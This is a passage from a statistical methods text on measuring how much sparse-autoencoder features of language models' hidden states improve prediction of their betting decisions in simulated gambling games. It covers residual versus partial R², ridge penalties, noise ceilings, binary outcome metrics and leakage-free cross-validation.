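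1. Predict the betting ratio from the balance and the round number with a random forest, and keep the residual.
2. Compute the rank correlation between each feature and this residual.
3. Keep the 200 features with the largest correlations, positive or negative.
4. Fit a ridge regression on those 200.

They did all of this using only the training folds, because a search through so many candidates will always find some that fit by luck. If all 131,072 features were independent noise, the best 200 would have rank correlations of at least about 0.03 with the 9,800 training bets. If they had also used the held-out bets to choose features, some of these chance correlations would have inflated the held-out score.

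Using the residual as the target is sensible, because ranking features by their correlation with the raw betting ratio could fill the list with features that track the balance. A researcher who wants to know what the features add to a complete log should also remove the effects of every covariate in that log before ranking.

Rank correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so one extreme activation cannot dominate it, but it gives rare features low scores. If a feature is active in only the share p of decisions with the highest bets, its rank correlation is only about √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.17 when p is 1% and 0.05 when p is 0.1%. Selecting features by rank correlation could therefore leave out a rare feature that reliably indicates enormous bets and choose a common one that is weakly related to all bets.

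The method also evaluates each feature separately, so it can select many near-copies of the same feature and miss one that is useful only in combination with others. The alternatives are to keep every feature and rely on the penalty, or to use a lasso regression, which fits all the features together and sets most weights to exactly zero. Whatever the method, the number of features to keep is another setting to tune on the training data.

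Selection also does not show that a feature is about gambling in general. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure in two other games: an investment game with a safe exit and three losing gambles, and a roulette-like mystery wheel. On Gemma, between 112 and 135 of the 200 features chosen for one game were also chosen for another. On LLaMA, the overlap was only 11 to 28 features. Even on Gemma, a readout fitted on one game predicted the others less accurately than always guessing their mean would, so the weights did not transfer although many of the features were the same.

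### Penalties for blocks of unequal size

The full model now contains a few covariates and hundreds or thousands of internal features. Ridge regression chooses weights that minimise

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the columns are standardised and uncorrelated, the effect is simple. With n training decisions, ridge multiplies each ordinary least-squares weight by n / (n + λ).

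A single λ for all columns can hide a real gain. Suppose there are 10,000 training decisions and five covariates that together explain 15% of the variance in the bets. A block of 1,000 hidden-state columns explains another 5%, and the rest is noise. All columns are standardised and uncorrelated. The baseline has a held-out R² of 0.150. The table shows the full model at its best penalties:

| Full model | Penalty on covariates | Penalty on hidden state | Full R² | Gain |
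|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared penalty | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.143 | −0.007 |
| Two penalties | 27 | 16,000 | 0.169 | +0.019 |

The five covariates need almost no penalty, because 10,000 decisions are enough to estimate five weights well. The 1,000 hidden-state columns need a strong penalty, or their weights will mostly fit noise. The shared penalty falls between the two and shrinks the covariates' weights by 29%. This worsens the predictions more than the hidden state improves them, so the researcher would report a negative gain even though the hidden state contains new information.

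Separate penalties do not require special software. Multiplying a column by a constant c divides its effective penalty by c². In the example, the researcher could multiply the standardised covariates by 24 and use a penalty of 16,000 throughout, giving the covariates an effective penalty of about 28. For the same reason, ridge regression on unstandardised columns imposes arbitrary penalties. A balance measured in cents would have one ten-thousandth of the effective penalty of the same balance in dollars.

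Another solution is stacking, which combines predictions instead of columns. The researcher fits one model on the log and another on the hidden state, each with its own penalty, and then regresses the bets on the two predictions. This last regression has only two slopes to estimate, however large the hidden state is. The predictions for each bet must come from models that were not trained on that bet, which requires a further split inside the training data. Otherwise the larger model's predictions will look too accurate and receive too much weight.

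Stacking can still understate the gain, because a hidden-state model trained to predict the bet may use much of its limited capacity to recover the balance, which is already in the log. A single regression with separate penalties for the hidden states and the logged covariates avoids this by letting the covariates account for the balance directly.

Cutting 131,072 features to 200 reduces the imbalance. Lee and colleagues used a fixed penalty of 100 for the readouts on SAE features alone. With about 9,800 training bets and standardised, uncorrelated columns, this penalty would shrink the weights by only 1%, so most of the protection against overfitting must come from selecting the 200 features.

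### The layer sweep in the betting study

Lee and colleagues ran the same procedure at layers 8, 12, 22, 25 and 30 of both Gemma and LLaMA. Besides the betting ratio and loss chasing, they predicted extreme betting, which means staking at least half the balance. The table gives some of the R² scores, all after removing the effects of the balance and the round number:

| Model, game and target | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 22 | Layer 25 | Layer 30 |
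|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine, betting ratio | 0.059 | 0.090 | 0.167 | 0.144 | 0.148 |
| Gemma, slot machine, loss chasing | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.052 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel, betting ratio | 0.051 | 0.055 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel, loss chasing | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.107 | 0.127 | 0.082 |
| LLaMA, slot machine, betting ratio | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
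| LLaMA, slot machine, loss chasing | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.105 |

The study used layer 22 throughout. It compared layers by their lowest R² across 13 combinations of model, game and target, which was 0.009 at layer 8, 0.006 at layer 12, 0.036 at layer 22, 0.037 at layer 25 and 0.036 at layer 30. The last three are practically tied, and layer 22 is the earliest of them. Judging each layer by its worst result makes it harder to choose a layer just to improve one favoured result, and preferring the earliest layer keeps the readout further from the output.

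The rule somewhat favours layer 22. All 13 combinations had already given a clear result at that layer, so a target that was readable only at another layer could not count against it. The sweep also left out one combination that had given a clear result at layer 22, extreme betting by LLaMA on the mystery wheel. Its R² there was 0.027, which would have lowered the layer's minimum.

The choice of layer affects one of the study's main findings. At layers 22, 25 and 30, the betting ratio is easier to predict than loss chasing in the slot machine and investment games, but loss chasing is easier to predict on the mystery wheel. At layers 8 and 12, Gemma's betting ratio is easier to predict on the mystery wheel too. At layer 12, LLaMA's loss chasing is easier to predict than its betting ratio in the slot machine game.

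For Gemma's slot machine bets, the score rises through the middle of the network, from 0.059 at layer 8 to 0.105 at layer 16 and 0.143 at layer 21. Layer 22 gives the highest score in the sweep. This rise suggests that the network computes something relevant to the bet in these layers, or at least puts it into a form that the readout can use. LLaMA's score hardly changes with depth, which is harder to interpret because the target still contains the effects of recent wins and losses, and an early layer could pick these up from the prompt.

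These scores are for the SAE features alone. The layer that predicts best by itself may not be the one that improves prediction most when added to a full log, so a researcher who wants the largest gain has to repeat the nested comparison at each layer and choose the layer on the training data.

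## Computing the gain and the residual R²

The scores in the betting study's layer sweep are residual R² values, not gains. Lee and colleagues subtracted the part of each betting ratio that the balance and round number could predict, then scored the SAE features on the remainder. The nested test instead gives one model both the covariates and the features. The two methods can give results that differ severalfold on the same data.

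### Three measures of improvement

Suppose the covariates predict 40% of the variance in the bets, and adding one internal feature raises this to 46%. The gain, ΔR², is then 0.46 − 0.40 = 0.06.

The partial R² divides the gain by the variance that the baseline left unexplained:

partial R² = ΔR² / (1 − R²(baseline model)) = 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10.

To compute the residual R², the researcher subtracts the baseline's prediction from each outcome and predicts the remainder, called the residual, from the internal features alone:

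residual R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors in predicting the residuals) / (sum of squared deviations of the residuals from their mean).

The partial R² and the residual R² are both shares of the variance that the baseline left unexplained. They differ because the full model used for the partial R² can adjust for the covariates when it uses the feature, while the readout used for the residual R² has only the feature. In this example, the residual R² could range from almost 0 to 0.10, depending on how closely the feature tracks the covariates.

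Some papers report a fourth number, f², which is the gain divided by the variance that the full model leaves unexplained, here 0.06 / 0.54 = 0.11. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) describes f² as a transformation of the partial R² with no upper limit.

### Why the residual R² is smaller

For linear regression, the relation between these measures follows from the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which concerns the weight that an ordinary least-squares regression gives to a feature alongside some covariates. A researcher can get the same weight by removing the covariates' linear effect from the feature and regressing the outcome on what is left. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces this result back to Yule in 1907 and points out that it is pure linear algebra, with no assumptions about how the data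 arose. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this removal is essential for the feature but optional for the outcome. Removing the covariates' effect from the outcome too leaves the weight unchanged but changes R².

Let Y be the outcome and F the feature, both scaled to variance 1. Let Ỹ and F̃ be the parts of Y and F that the covariates cannot linearly predict. Suppose the covariates explain 75% of the variance in F.

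1. The baseline explains 0.40 of Y, so the variance of Ỹ is 0.60.
2. The covariates explain 0.75 of F, so the variance of F̃ is 0.25.
3. Ỹ is uncorrelated with every covariate, because the regression would otherwise have used the correlation to improve its predictions. It is therefore also uncorrelated with the part of F that the covariates predict. This means that Ỹ has the same covariance with F as with F̃. By the same reasoning, Y has that covariance with F̃ too.
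4. With a single predictor, R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances. A gain of 0.06 corresponds to a squared covariance of 0.015.

The same 0.015 then gives three results, depending on which variances go underneath it:

| Outcome | Feature | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | residualised | 0.015 / (1 × 0.25) | 0.06, the gain |
| residualised | residualised | 0.015 / (0.60 × 0.25) | 0.10, the partial R² |
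| residualised | original | 0.015 / (0.60 × 1) | 0.025, the residual R² |

The last two rows differ only in the variance of the feature, so

residual R² = partial R² × (1 − R² of the feature on the covariates) = 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025.

The covariates account for three quarters of the feature's variation. That variation acts as noise because the target is no longer linearly related to the covariates. The feature raises the full model's R² by 0.06, but the residual R² is 0.025, so a researcher who looked at the residual R² alone might dismiss the feature.

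*The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022) lists the first row's formula among properties of R² that are "not necessarily widely known".

With several features, the residual R² still cannot exceed the partial R² in the linear case, but the shortfall may be smaller. Suppose one feature mixes the balance with the model's boldness and another contains only the balance. A linear readout can subtract the second from the first to recover the boldness, which leaves no shortfall. The whole hidden state probably allows many such subtractions. However, choosing features by their correlation with the residual tends to prevent them. The residual no longer contains the balance, so a feature that contains only the balance is uncorrelated with it and is not selected.

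The same problem occurs in other fields. Freckleton (2002), in *On the Misuse of Residuals in Ecology*, criticised ecologists for regressing residuals instead of using multiple regression. Chen, Hribar and Melessa, in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, examined a procedure from accounting research that uses the residuals of one regression as the outcome of the next. They found biased coefficients and standard errors that can lead to both false positives and false negatives. The size of the bias depends on the correlations between the predictors in the two regressions, as the calculation above suggests.

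Geneticists use the shortcut for screening. *Genome-Wide Detection of Allele Specific Copy Number Variation Associated with Insulin Resistance* tested genetic markers against residuals from a model of non-genetic factors, then re-analysed the 1,000 most promising locations with the full model. The residual test is conservative and could have missed some interesting markers, but it saved a lot of computing. The same approach would suit a dictionary of 131,072 SAE features, where one could use the residual to choose candidates and then report the gain from a full model.

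### Residualising the features as well

A researcher can recover the partial R² by residualising both the outcome and the features on the covariates. This also works for ridge regression if the covariates carry no penalty, because fitting residuals to residuals on the training data then gives the features exactly the same weights as a joint ridge regression. Residualising both sides also protects against omissions when there are many covariates to choose from. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) explains that this adjusts for covariates that help predict either the outcome or the feature, while selecting covariates based on the outcome alone can miss some of them.

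Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, compared two of these options on neural networks that predict molecular properties. The covariates described a molecule's composition, meaning which atoms it contains and in what proportions. Steier wanted to measure what the networks' activations revealed beyond composition, such as how the atoms are arranged. Composition alone explained 0.389 of the variance in one electronic property, the HOMO-LUMO gap. Removing composition only from the activations of one network, ViSNet, gave a score of 0.444. Removing it from the outcome as well gave 0.826.

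Most of the difference comes from the denominator, since 0.444 divided by the remaining 0.611 is 0.73. The rest may arise because the target is easier for the ridge regression to fit once the variation due to composition is removed. The formulas are exact for ordinary least squares on a single dataset. With penalties and held-out data, they are a good guide to which number should be larger, but they won't match the results to the second decimal place.

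Steier's results also show why a gain can be hard to interpret without its denominator:

| Property | Explained by composition | Best network's addition | Share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dipole moment | 0.199 | 0.298 | 37% |
| Polarisability | 0.868 | 0.081 | 61% |

Each share is the gain calculated from his scores, divided by the variance that composition left unexplained. The gain is much larger for the dipole moment, but the best network for polarisability explained a larger share of the remaining variance. For a monitor, the gain usually matters more because it shows how much better the predictions become. The partial R² is more useful for comparing tasks with baselines of different strength.

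### When the deconfounder misses something

The argument that the residual R² is too small assumes that the covariates can't predict any of the residual. Even a flexible learner such as a random forest rarely leaves such a residual, because with limited data it smooths over sharp changes and underestimates extremes. Internal features that encode the covariates can then predict what the learner missed.

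Suppose the balance and round number could explain 40% of the variance in the bets, but the forest explains only 30%. The residual then contains 70% of the variance, including the 10% that the balance and round number could still explain. A hidden state that perfectly recorded the balance and round number, and nothing else relevant, could reach a residual R² of 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14, even though its true partial R² would be 0.

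Steier showed how large this leftover signal can be, although he removed the covariates from the activations rather than from the outcome. As a check, he removed the activations' linear relation to a molecule's composition, then used them to predict its average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression scored about −0.003 on the networks he tested. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored between 0.68 and 0.95, because the activations still contained nonlinear traces of composition that the trees could use. Steier recommends linear readouts for residualised activations.

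Even a linear readout can pick up effects of observable variables that the forest missed. If the forest has smoothed over a jump in betting at a balance of $50, and one SAE feature switches on at about that balance, a ridge regression can use the feature to predict the jump.

To check the deconfounder, the researcher can fit a different flexible learner to predict the residual from the same covariates. If the learner's R² on held-out data is clearly above zero, the deconfounder has missed some of the signal in the covariates, and the internal features may be picking up that signal.

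A forest can also remove too much from its own training data, because it fits the bets it was trained on more closely than new ones. The training residuals are then too small, and a readout trained on them makes predictions that are too close to zero. If every prediction is half as large as it should be, the readout loses a quarter of its R². A random forest makes this easy to fix, because each training bet can be predicted using only the trees that were not trained on it.

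The nested test has no separate deconfounding step, but it is vulnerable to the same omission because a weak baseline also inflates the gain. Its basic formula stays the same when flexible learners replace linear regression. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) defines a nonparametric partial R² that replaces the linear prediction with the best possible prediction of any form.

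### The recipe in the betting study

In the procedure from the previous section, Lee and colleagues combine a random forest with a ridge regression on 200 selected SAE features. As an example, suppose the gambler with $55 bets $15, a ratio of 0.273, in a game from the fifth held out for testing.

1. The forest, fitted only on the other games, predicts a ratio of 0.210 for a balance of $55 in round 6. (The next section explains why the held-out games must play no part in this.)
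2. Subtracting that prediction leaves a residual of 0.063. The model has bet somewhat more than usual for its situation.
3. The ridge regression, given the strengths of the 200 features, might predict a residual of 0.020.
4. The error is then 0.043, so the squared error is 0.0018. Had the readout predicted zero, it would have been 0.0040.
5. The R² for this fifth of the games compares all such squared errors with the variation in the residuals, and the reported score is the average over the five fifths.

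The results at layer 22 cover two models, three games and three targets:

| Model and game | Bets | Loss chasing | Betting ratio | Extreme betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 12,246 | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.051 |
| Gemma, investment game | 5,735 | 0.007 | 0.203 | 0.013 |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 8,948 | 0.107 | 0.072 | −0.022 |
| LLaMA, slot machine | 45,551 | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
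| LLaMA, investment game | 2,064 | 0.021 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| LLaMA, mystery wheel | 57,220 | 0.145 | 0.070 | 0.027 |

(The scores for loss chasing use only bets that follow a loss.)

The scores range from −0.022 to 0.307 and are shares of the residual variance. Multiplying a score by the share of the total variance that the forest left unexplained converts it to a share of the total. If the forest had explained 20% of the variance in Gemma's slot machine bets, the score of 0.167 would be multiplied by 0.8, giving about 0.134 of the total.

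The forest removes only what it can learn from two covariates, so the residual still reflects the prompt condition and the recent history of play. A residual R² of 0.167 therefore does not show that the SAE features would add 0.167 to the R² of a predictor that used the full log.

The prompt may account for some of this score. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure separately for prompts with and without the invitation to set a target, Gemma's scores were 0.153 and 0.063, both below the 0.167 for all prompts together. The pooled readout can score higher by distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, which a readout trained on only one kind cannot do. Smaller training sets may also explain part of the drop.

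The forest seems to have handled the balance well in at least one case, fixed betting. There the balance determines the ratio, so any residual is the forest's own error. SAE features that carry some information about the balance could have predicted a systematic error, but their scores were −0.002 for Gemma and −0.003 for LLaMA.

### Scores below zero

The lowest score in the table is −0.022, for Gemma's extreme betting on the mystery wheel. This means the readout's total squared error was 2.2% larger than the error from always predicting the mean.

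This happens when a readout has learned patterns in the training data that do not hold in new games. Suppose its predictions are unrelated to the outcome and have a variance 0.022 times the outcome's. That variance only adds to the error, so R² is −0.022. The readout had very little to learn from in this case, because Gemma staked at least half its balance in only about 0.2% of its bets on the wheel.

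A useless readout will usually score somewhat below zero, and the more flexible it is, the more noise it fits and the lower it scores. Lee and colleagues shuffled the outcomes to break their link to the hidden states and reran the procedure. For Gemma's betting ratio on the mystery wheel, read at layer 24, the shuffled data scored −0.099 on average, and the real data scored 0.058.

Even a constant prediction can score slightly below zero, because the constant is the mean over the training games. If the held-out games happen to contain bolder bets, that mean will be too low for them. A negative R² does not mean that the internal features carry negative information, or that the model does the opposite of what they indicate.

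### The noise ceiling

A perfect R² of 1 is out of reach when the language model samples its bets at random. In the earlier example, the gambler with $55 bets $10, $15 or $20 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so even the best prediction of the ratio, 0.245, is wrong every time. The variance of the ratio around this value is

0.5 × (0.182 − 0.245)² + 0.3 × (0.273 − 0.245)² + 0.2 × (0.364 − 0.245)² ≈ 0.0050.

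Suppose this is typical of all prompts, and the variance of the ratio across all bets is 0.0084. Random sampling then accounts for about 60% of the variance. No predictor that sees only the prompt, or a hidden state computed from it, can explain more than the other 40%:

noise ceiling = 1 − (average variance within a prompt) / (total variance) = 0.40.

If the baseline has an R² of 0.14 and the ceiling is 0.40, the internal features can add at most 0.40 − 0.14 = 0.26. Features that add 0.06 therefore provide 0.06 / 0.26 = 23% of the possible gain, although their partial R² is only 0.06 / 0.86 = 0.07. The ceiling also limits the residual R², which in this example cannot exceed 0.26 / 0.86 = 0.30, so a score of 0.167 would be more than half of the maximum.

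There are two ways to estimate the ceiling. If the model answers immediately, the researcher can read the probability of each possible bet from its output and compute the variance as above. If a bet takes several tokens to write, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

The other way to estimate the ceiling is to run each prompt again and measure how much the bets vary. Two runs per prompt are enough if there are many prompts. Half the squared difference between the two ratios is an unbiased estimate of the variance within that prompt, and the researcher averages these estimates over all prompts. Equivalently, the correlation between the first and second runs, taken across prompts, estimates the ceiling. If that correlation is 0.40, no predictor based on the prompt can be expected to reach an R² above 0.40.

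The repeated runs must use the same sampling settings as the original experiment, and must leave out decisions to stop if the analysis does. If the model reasons before it bets and the researcher recorded the hidden state after that reasoning, the repeats should start from the end of the reasoning. This usually raises the ceiling, because the reasoning has already settled some of what was random at the end of the prompt.

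The ceiling is an estimate, and its uncertainty matters more when the baseline is close to the ceiling. If the ceiling in the example could be between 0.35 and 0.45, the features' share of the available improvement is between 19% and 29%. Researchers should report the gain as the main result and give the share alongside it.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions have only two outcomes, such as whether to stop or whether to stake at least half the balance. R² is a poor guide to these when one outcome is rare. Suppose a model makes an extreme bet 2% of the time on half of its prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A perfect predictor knows which kind of prompt it has and gives exactly the right probability. The table compares it with a predictor that always says 6%:

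| Measure | Always 6% | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0 | 0.028 |
| Log loss, in bits | 0.327 | 0.305 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.68 |

The perfect predictor distinguishes prompts whose risks differ by a factor of five, but its R², the noise ceiling, is only 0.028 because nearly all of the variance comes from chance. Lee and colleagues' low R² values for extreme betting may partly reflect such a ceiling. The highest, 0.307, came from LLaMA in the investment game, where it made extreme bets about 36% of the time.

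AUROC depends only on how a predictor ranks the decisions, while log loss depends on the probabilities themselves. If a baseline gives 0.6 to every decision that turns out to be an extreme bet and 0.4 to every other, its ranking is perfect and its AUROC is 1. A full model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 also has an AUROC of 1, so the gain in AUROC is zero. But the log loss falls from 0.74 bits to 0.15, because the full model's probabilities are much closer to the actual outcomes.

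Log loss heavily penalizes overconfident predictions that turn out wrong. If an extreme bet does not happen, a predictor that gave it 99% has a loss of 6.6 bits, while one that gave it 80% has a loss of 2.3 bits. A few very confident mistakes can hide a real improvement in ranking. If adding the hidden state improves AUROC but worsens log loss, the full model has probably become overconfident, and a stronger regularization penalty may fix it.

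Neither measure shows how many false alarms a monitor would raise. Suppose 100 of 10,000 bets are extreme, and a monitor flags 80 of them along with 10% of the others. It raises 1,070 alarms, of which 7.5% are correct. Its AUROC could still be quite high, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the outcome is.

For the nested test, log loss is the better main measure. Its reduction is the usable information that the internal states add, and it has a counterpart to the partial R². *Statistical details of the default priors in the Bambi library* (2017) gives a formula for a generalised partial correlation, whose square can be written as

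1 − exp(−2 × improvement in log-likelihood / n),

where n is the number of decisions and the log-likelihood is minus the total log loss in natural logarithms. For outcomes with normally distributed errors, this equals the ordinary partial R². For the perfect predictor in the table, it is about 0.03.

Dividing by n is essential because the total improvement in log-likelihood grows with the size of the dataset. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that adding SAE features to simple properties of the words improved the log-likelihood of predictions of people's reading times by 38.4. The residual R² would be 0.14 if there were 500 observations and 0.008 if there were 10,000.

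The residual shortcut does not carry over exactly to yes-or-no decisions, because the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem applies to least squares and not to logistic regression. It is safer to fit one logistic regression on the covariates and another on the covariates plus the internal features, then take the difference between their held-out log losses.

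## Splitting the data without leakage

When the gambler with $55 belongs to a held-out game, the forest that predicts its bet from the balance and round number has to be trained only on other games. If its training data include the held-out game, information about the outcomes to be scored gets into the fitted models. This leakage makes internal features look better at predicting new decisions than they are. It can enter at any step that learns from the data, or through the split itself when closely related decisions end up on both sides.

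### A deconfounder that has seen the answers

If a researcher fits the deconfounder on all the bets and computes the residuals before splitting the data, each held-out residual is a bet's ratio minus a prediction that depends partly on that same ratio. In a common situation, such as a balance of $90 in round 2, one bet among hundreds has little influence on the prediction. But in a situation that occurs only once, a flexible deconfounder can reproduce the bet's ratio almost exactly, which leaves a residual near zero.

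Fitting the deconfounder on all the data can raise R² because it removes the bets that are hardest to predict. Suppose that among 100 held-out bets, the squared residual averages 0.04 in common situations, and the internal features predict half of it. In rare situations, the internal features predict none of it. A deconfounder fitted on other games predicts the rare bets from dissimilar ones, so their squared residual averages 0.08, whereas one fitted on all the data leaves them with a residual of zero.

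| Bets in rare situations | R², fitted on other games | R², fitted on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 of 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Both columns use the same internal features. When fewer decisions are labelled, a larger share of them fall in situations with no close match, which makes the leak worse.

Lee and colleagues ran their analysis both ways. The gap was largest for a yes-or-no version of loss chasing, which records whether the ratio of bet to balance rose after a loss. These are the residual R² scores:

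| Model and game | Loss chasing, all data | Loss chasing, inside the fold | Betting ratio, all data | Betting ratio, inside the fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, slot machine | 0.244 | 0.237 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Gemma, investment game | 0.475 | 0.243 | – | – |
| Gemma, mystery wheel | 0.482 | 0.108 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| LLaMA, slot machine | 0.325 | 0.323 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| LLaMA, investment game | 0.381 | 0.157 | – | – |
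| LLaMA, mystery wheel | 0.779 | 0.293 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

When LLaMA's hidden states are used to predict whether it will chase its losses on the wheel, fitting the forest inside the fold lowers the score from 0.779 to 0.293. The higher score alone would make this behaviour look much more predictable than it is. The score for the betting ratio stays the same to three decimal places, and the score for loss chasing in the slot machine game hardly changes.

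Lee and colleagues attribute the inflation to a shortage of labels after losses. That fits LLaMA's investment game, where only 865 decisions followed a loss, but it fits LLaMA's mystery wheel less well. LLaMA placed more bets there than in any other game, and most of them followed a loss, since about 65% of spins lose. The largest gap in the table therefore probably has some further cause. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the R² for the betting ratio was not inflated because the ratio varies little, but R² is a share of the variance, so a small variance should not prevent inflation. More likely, the forest had enough similar bets to learn from.

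Two details may slightly exaggerate the difference. Lee and colleagues compared the two versions at layers selected mostly by the leaky version. If the forest overfits its training bets, as the previous section described, the fold-internal score will also be too low. Neither detail justifies fitting the forest on all the data.

### Keeping each game in one fold

The nested test can also leak through the way the data is split. Gemma's 12,246 slot machine bets come from 1,596 games, or nearly eight per game. The prompt in round 7 repeats almost everything in the round 6 prompt, so the two hidden states are likely to be similar. If a researcher assigns individual bets to folds at random, most test bets will have closely related bets from the same game in the training data.

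A high-dimensional hidden state may then let the readout identify the game. Suppose again that each game has its own level of boldness, which accounts for half the variance in the betting ratio, and that the only relevant information in the hidden state is which game is being played. If eight rounds of a game are in the training set and two are in the test set, a readout that identifies the game can predict the bets in those two from the average of the other eight. By the formula used earlier for past bets, its R² is 8 / (2 × 9) = 0.44. In a new game it would be 0. A baseline with a few covariates may be unable to identify games, in which case nearly all of this 0.44 would appear as a gain from the hidden state. Random splitting also allows later bets to help predict earlier ones, which no monitor could do.

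The remedy is to put all the data from each game in the same fold. Lee and colleagues did this for their main readouts, so no game appears in both the training and the test data.

They also report a layer sweep that split the rounds of each game across folds, and its scores were not inflated. Of the ten combinations in the table above, eight scored lower than in the fold-internal analysis, one scored the same, and only Gemma's betting ratio in the slot machine game scored higher (0.165 against 0.161). The sweep may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting games across folds. A readout limited to 200 SAE features may also be too small to identify individual games among some 1,600. The risk of leakage should be greater with a raw hidden state of several thousand entries.

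### What each grouping tests

Grouping folds by game does not prevent leakage when different games share a prompt. All 50 games that Gemma plays under a given prompt condition open with exactly the same prompt, so their hidden states at that point are identical apart from rounding. With five folds, about 40 copies of each opening prompt are in the training set and about 10 are in the test set. The readout can therefore predict an opening bet by outputting the average training bet for that prompt.

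Having the same prompts in both the training and test folds is acceptable for a monitor that will be used on those prompts, but it can bias the nested test. This is because a probe on the hidden state can learn a separate average for each of the 32 opening prompts, which a baseline with five yes-or-no columns for the extra passages cannot do. Keeping all bets from the same situation in one fold prevents the probe from reusing those averages on the test data.

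| Kept in one fold | What is new in the test data | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Other rounds of known games | The readout can fill gaps in games it has seen |
| All bets of a game | Games | It works on new games with familiar prompts |
| All bets from one situation | Situations | It does more than recall the usual bet for a situation |
| All bets under a prompt condition | Combinations of instructions | It works when the instructions change |

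The researcher has to decide when two prompts count as the same situation. The definition could require identical prompts, or only a match on coarser features, such as the balance, the round number and the last result. Coarser definitions make the test harder because they also keep near-copies of a test prompt out of the training data.

If the data are grouped by situation alone, rounds 6 and 7 of one game can land in different folds because they are different situations, and the readout can again recognise the game. A researcher can prevent both problems by removing from the training data every bet that shares a game or a situation with a test bet. This discards data, possibly a lot of it. Lee and colleagues ran their nested comparison twice, once grouped by game and once by what they call "state", presumably the recurring situation. Most of the SAE features' gain over the richest log disappeared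 when they grouped by state.

Grouping by prompt condition avoids the drawback, since each game has only one condition and prompts from different conditions are never identical. The instructions in the test data are also new. Lee and colleagues tried this with yes-or-no loss chasing, at layer 24 of Gemma and layer 16 of LLaMA:

| Game | Gemma, unseen prompt conditions | LLaMA, unseen prompt conditions |
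|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | 0.228 | 0.326 |
| Investment game | 0.203 | 0.061 |
| Mystery wheel | 0.126 | 0.314 |

All six scores are higher than almost all of those from data with shuffled labels, so the readouts do not need to be fitted on the same instructions they are tested on. Most are close to the fold-internal scores in the earlier table. The exception is LLaMA's score on the investment game, which is 0.061 here and 0.157 in that table. The two tests used different layers, though, so the new prompts may not have caused the drop.

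The held-out prompts are only partly new, because the 32 slot machine conditions are combinations of five passages, and every passage in a held-out combination may also occur in training. A harder test would train on the 16 conditions without the invitation to set a target and test on the 16 that contain it. Testing on a new game is harder still, and Gemma's readouts for the betting ratio did worse there than guessing the mean, as an earlier section described.

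This test also does not rule out that a readout relies on facts the prompt states under every condition, such as the last result. In a related check on the same label, Lee and colleagues list all of Gemma's slot machine bets, not only those after a loss. If bets that did not follow a loss count as "no", a readout can score well partly by detecting whether the last bet lost. That ability would carry over to new prompt conditions even if the readout detected no disposition to chase losses.

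### Confound removal that leaks

Brain researchers encountered both kinds of leakage before anyone applied these methods to language models that gamble. They often predict something about a person from brain recordings and want to remove the effects of nuisance variables such as age or head movement. The usual method, called confound regression, is to regress each feature on those variables and keep the residuals.

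Several of these studies refit the regression for every split. *Family lexicon* (2024), which used language models to predict brain activity for familiar names, treated name length as the nuisance variable. For each split, the researchers fitted a regression from name length to brain activity on the training items, then subtracted its predictions from the brain activity for both the training and the test items. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* also uses the training data alone to standardise the nuisance variables before the regression. *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI* (2020) compares removing nuisance variables from the brain features outside the cross-validation loop with removing them inside it. For the outcome, it considers only leaving them in or removing them with weights learned on the training data.

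Refitting in each fold turned out not to be enough. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, showed that confound regression can put information about the nuisance variable into the features, even when researchers fit it correctly inside each fold. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.51 among people with depression and 0.50 among everyone else. Subtracting the group averages gives these values:

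| Group | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.51 | 0.49 |
| No depression | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction turns a feature that carried almost no information about depression into one whose exact value identifies the group. A linear model can barely use such small differences, but a decision tree can separate the four values perfectly.

Hamdan and colleagues found this in a realistic case. They used 6,016 features of recorded speech to predict which of 126 people had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. Removing information would normally lower the AUROC, but it rose to 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and a depression score from the features. It was 0.91 when they removed only the depression score.

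A rise could be genuine if the nuisance variable had been masking a real signal. To check, they shuffled each feature across people before removing the depression score. Shuffled features contain no information about ADHD, so the forest should have performed at chance, but it scored 0.84. The correction had added information about the depression score to the features, and that score is strongly related to the diagnosis.

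They did not find the problem with linear models, though they do not rule it out. In simulations with random forests, the problem grew with the number of features and appeared when the features had skewed distributions. The shuffling check is useful but can miss the problem, as it did in one of their simulations.

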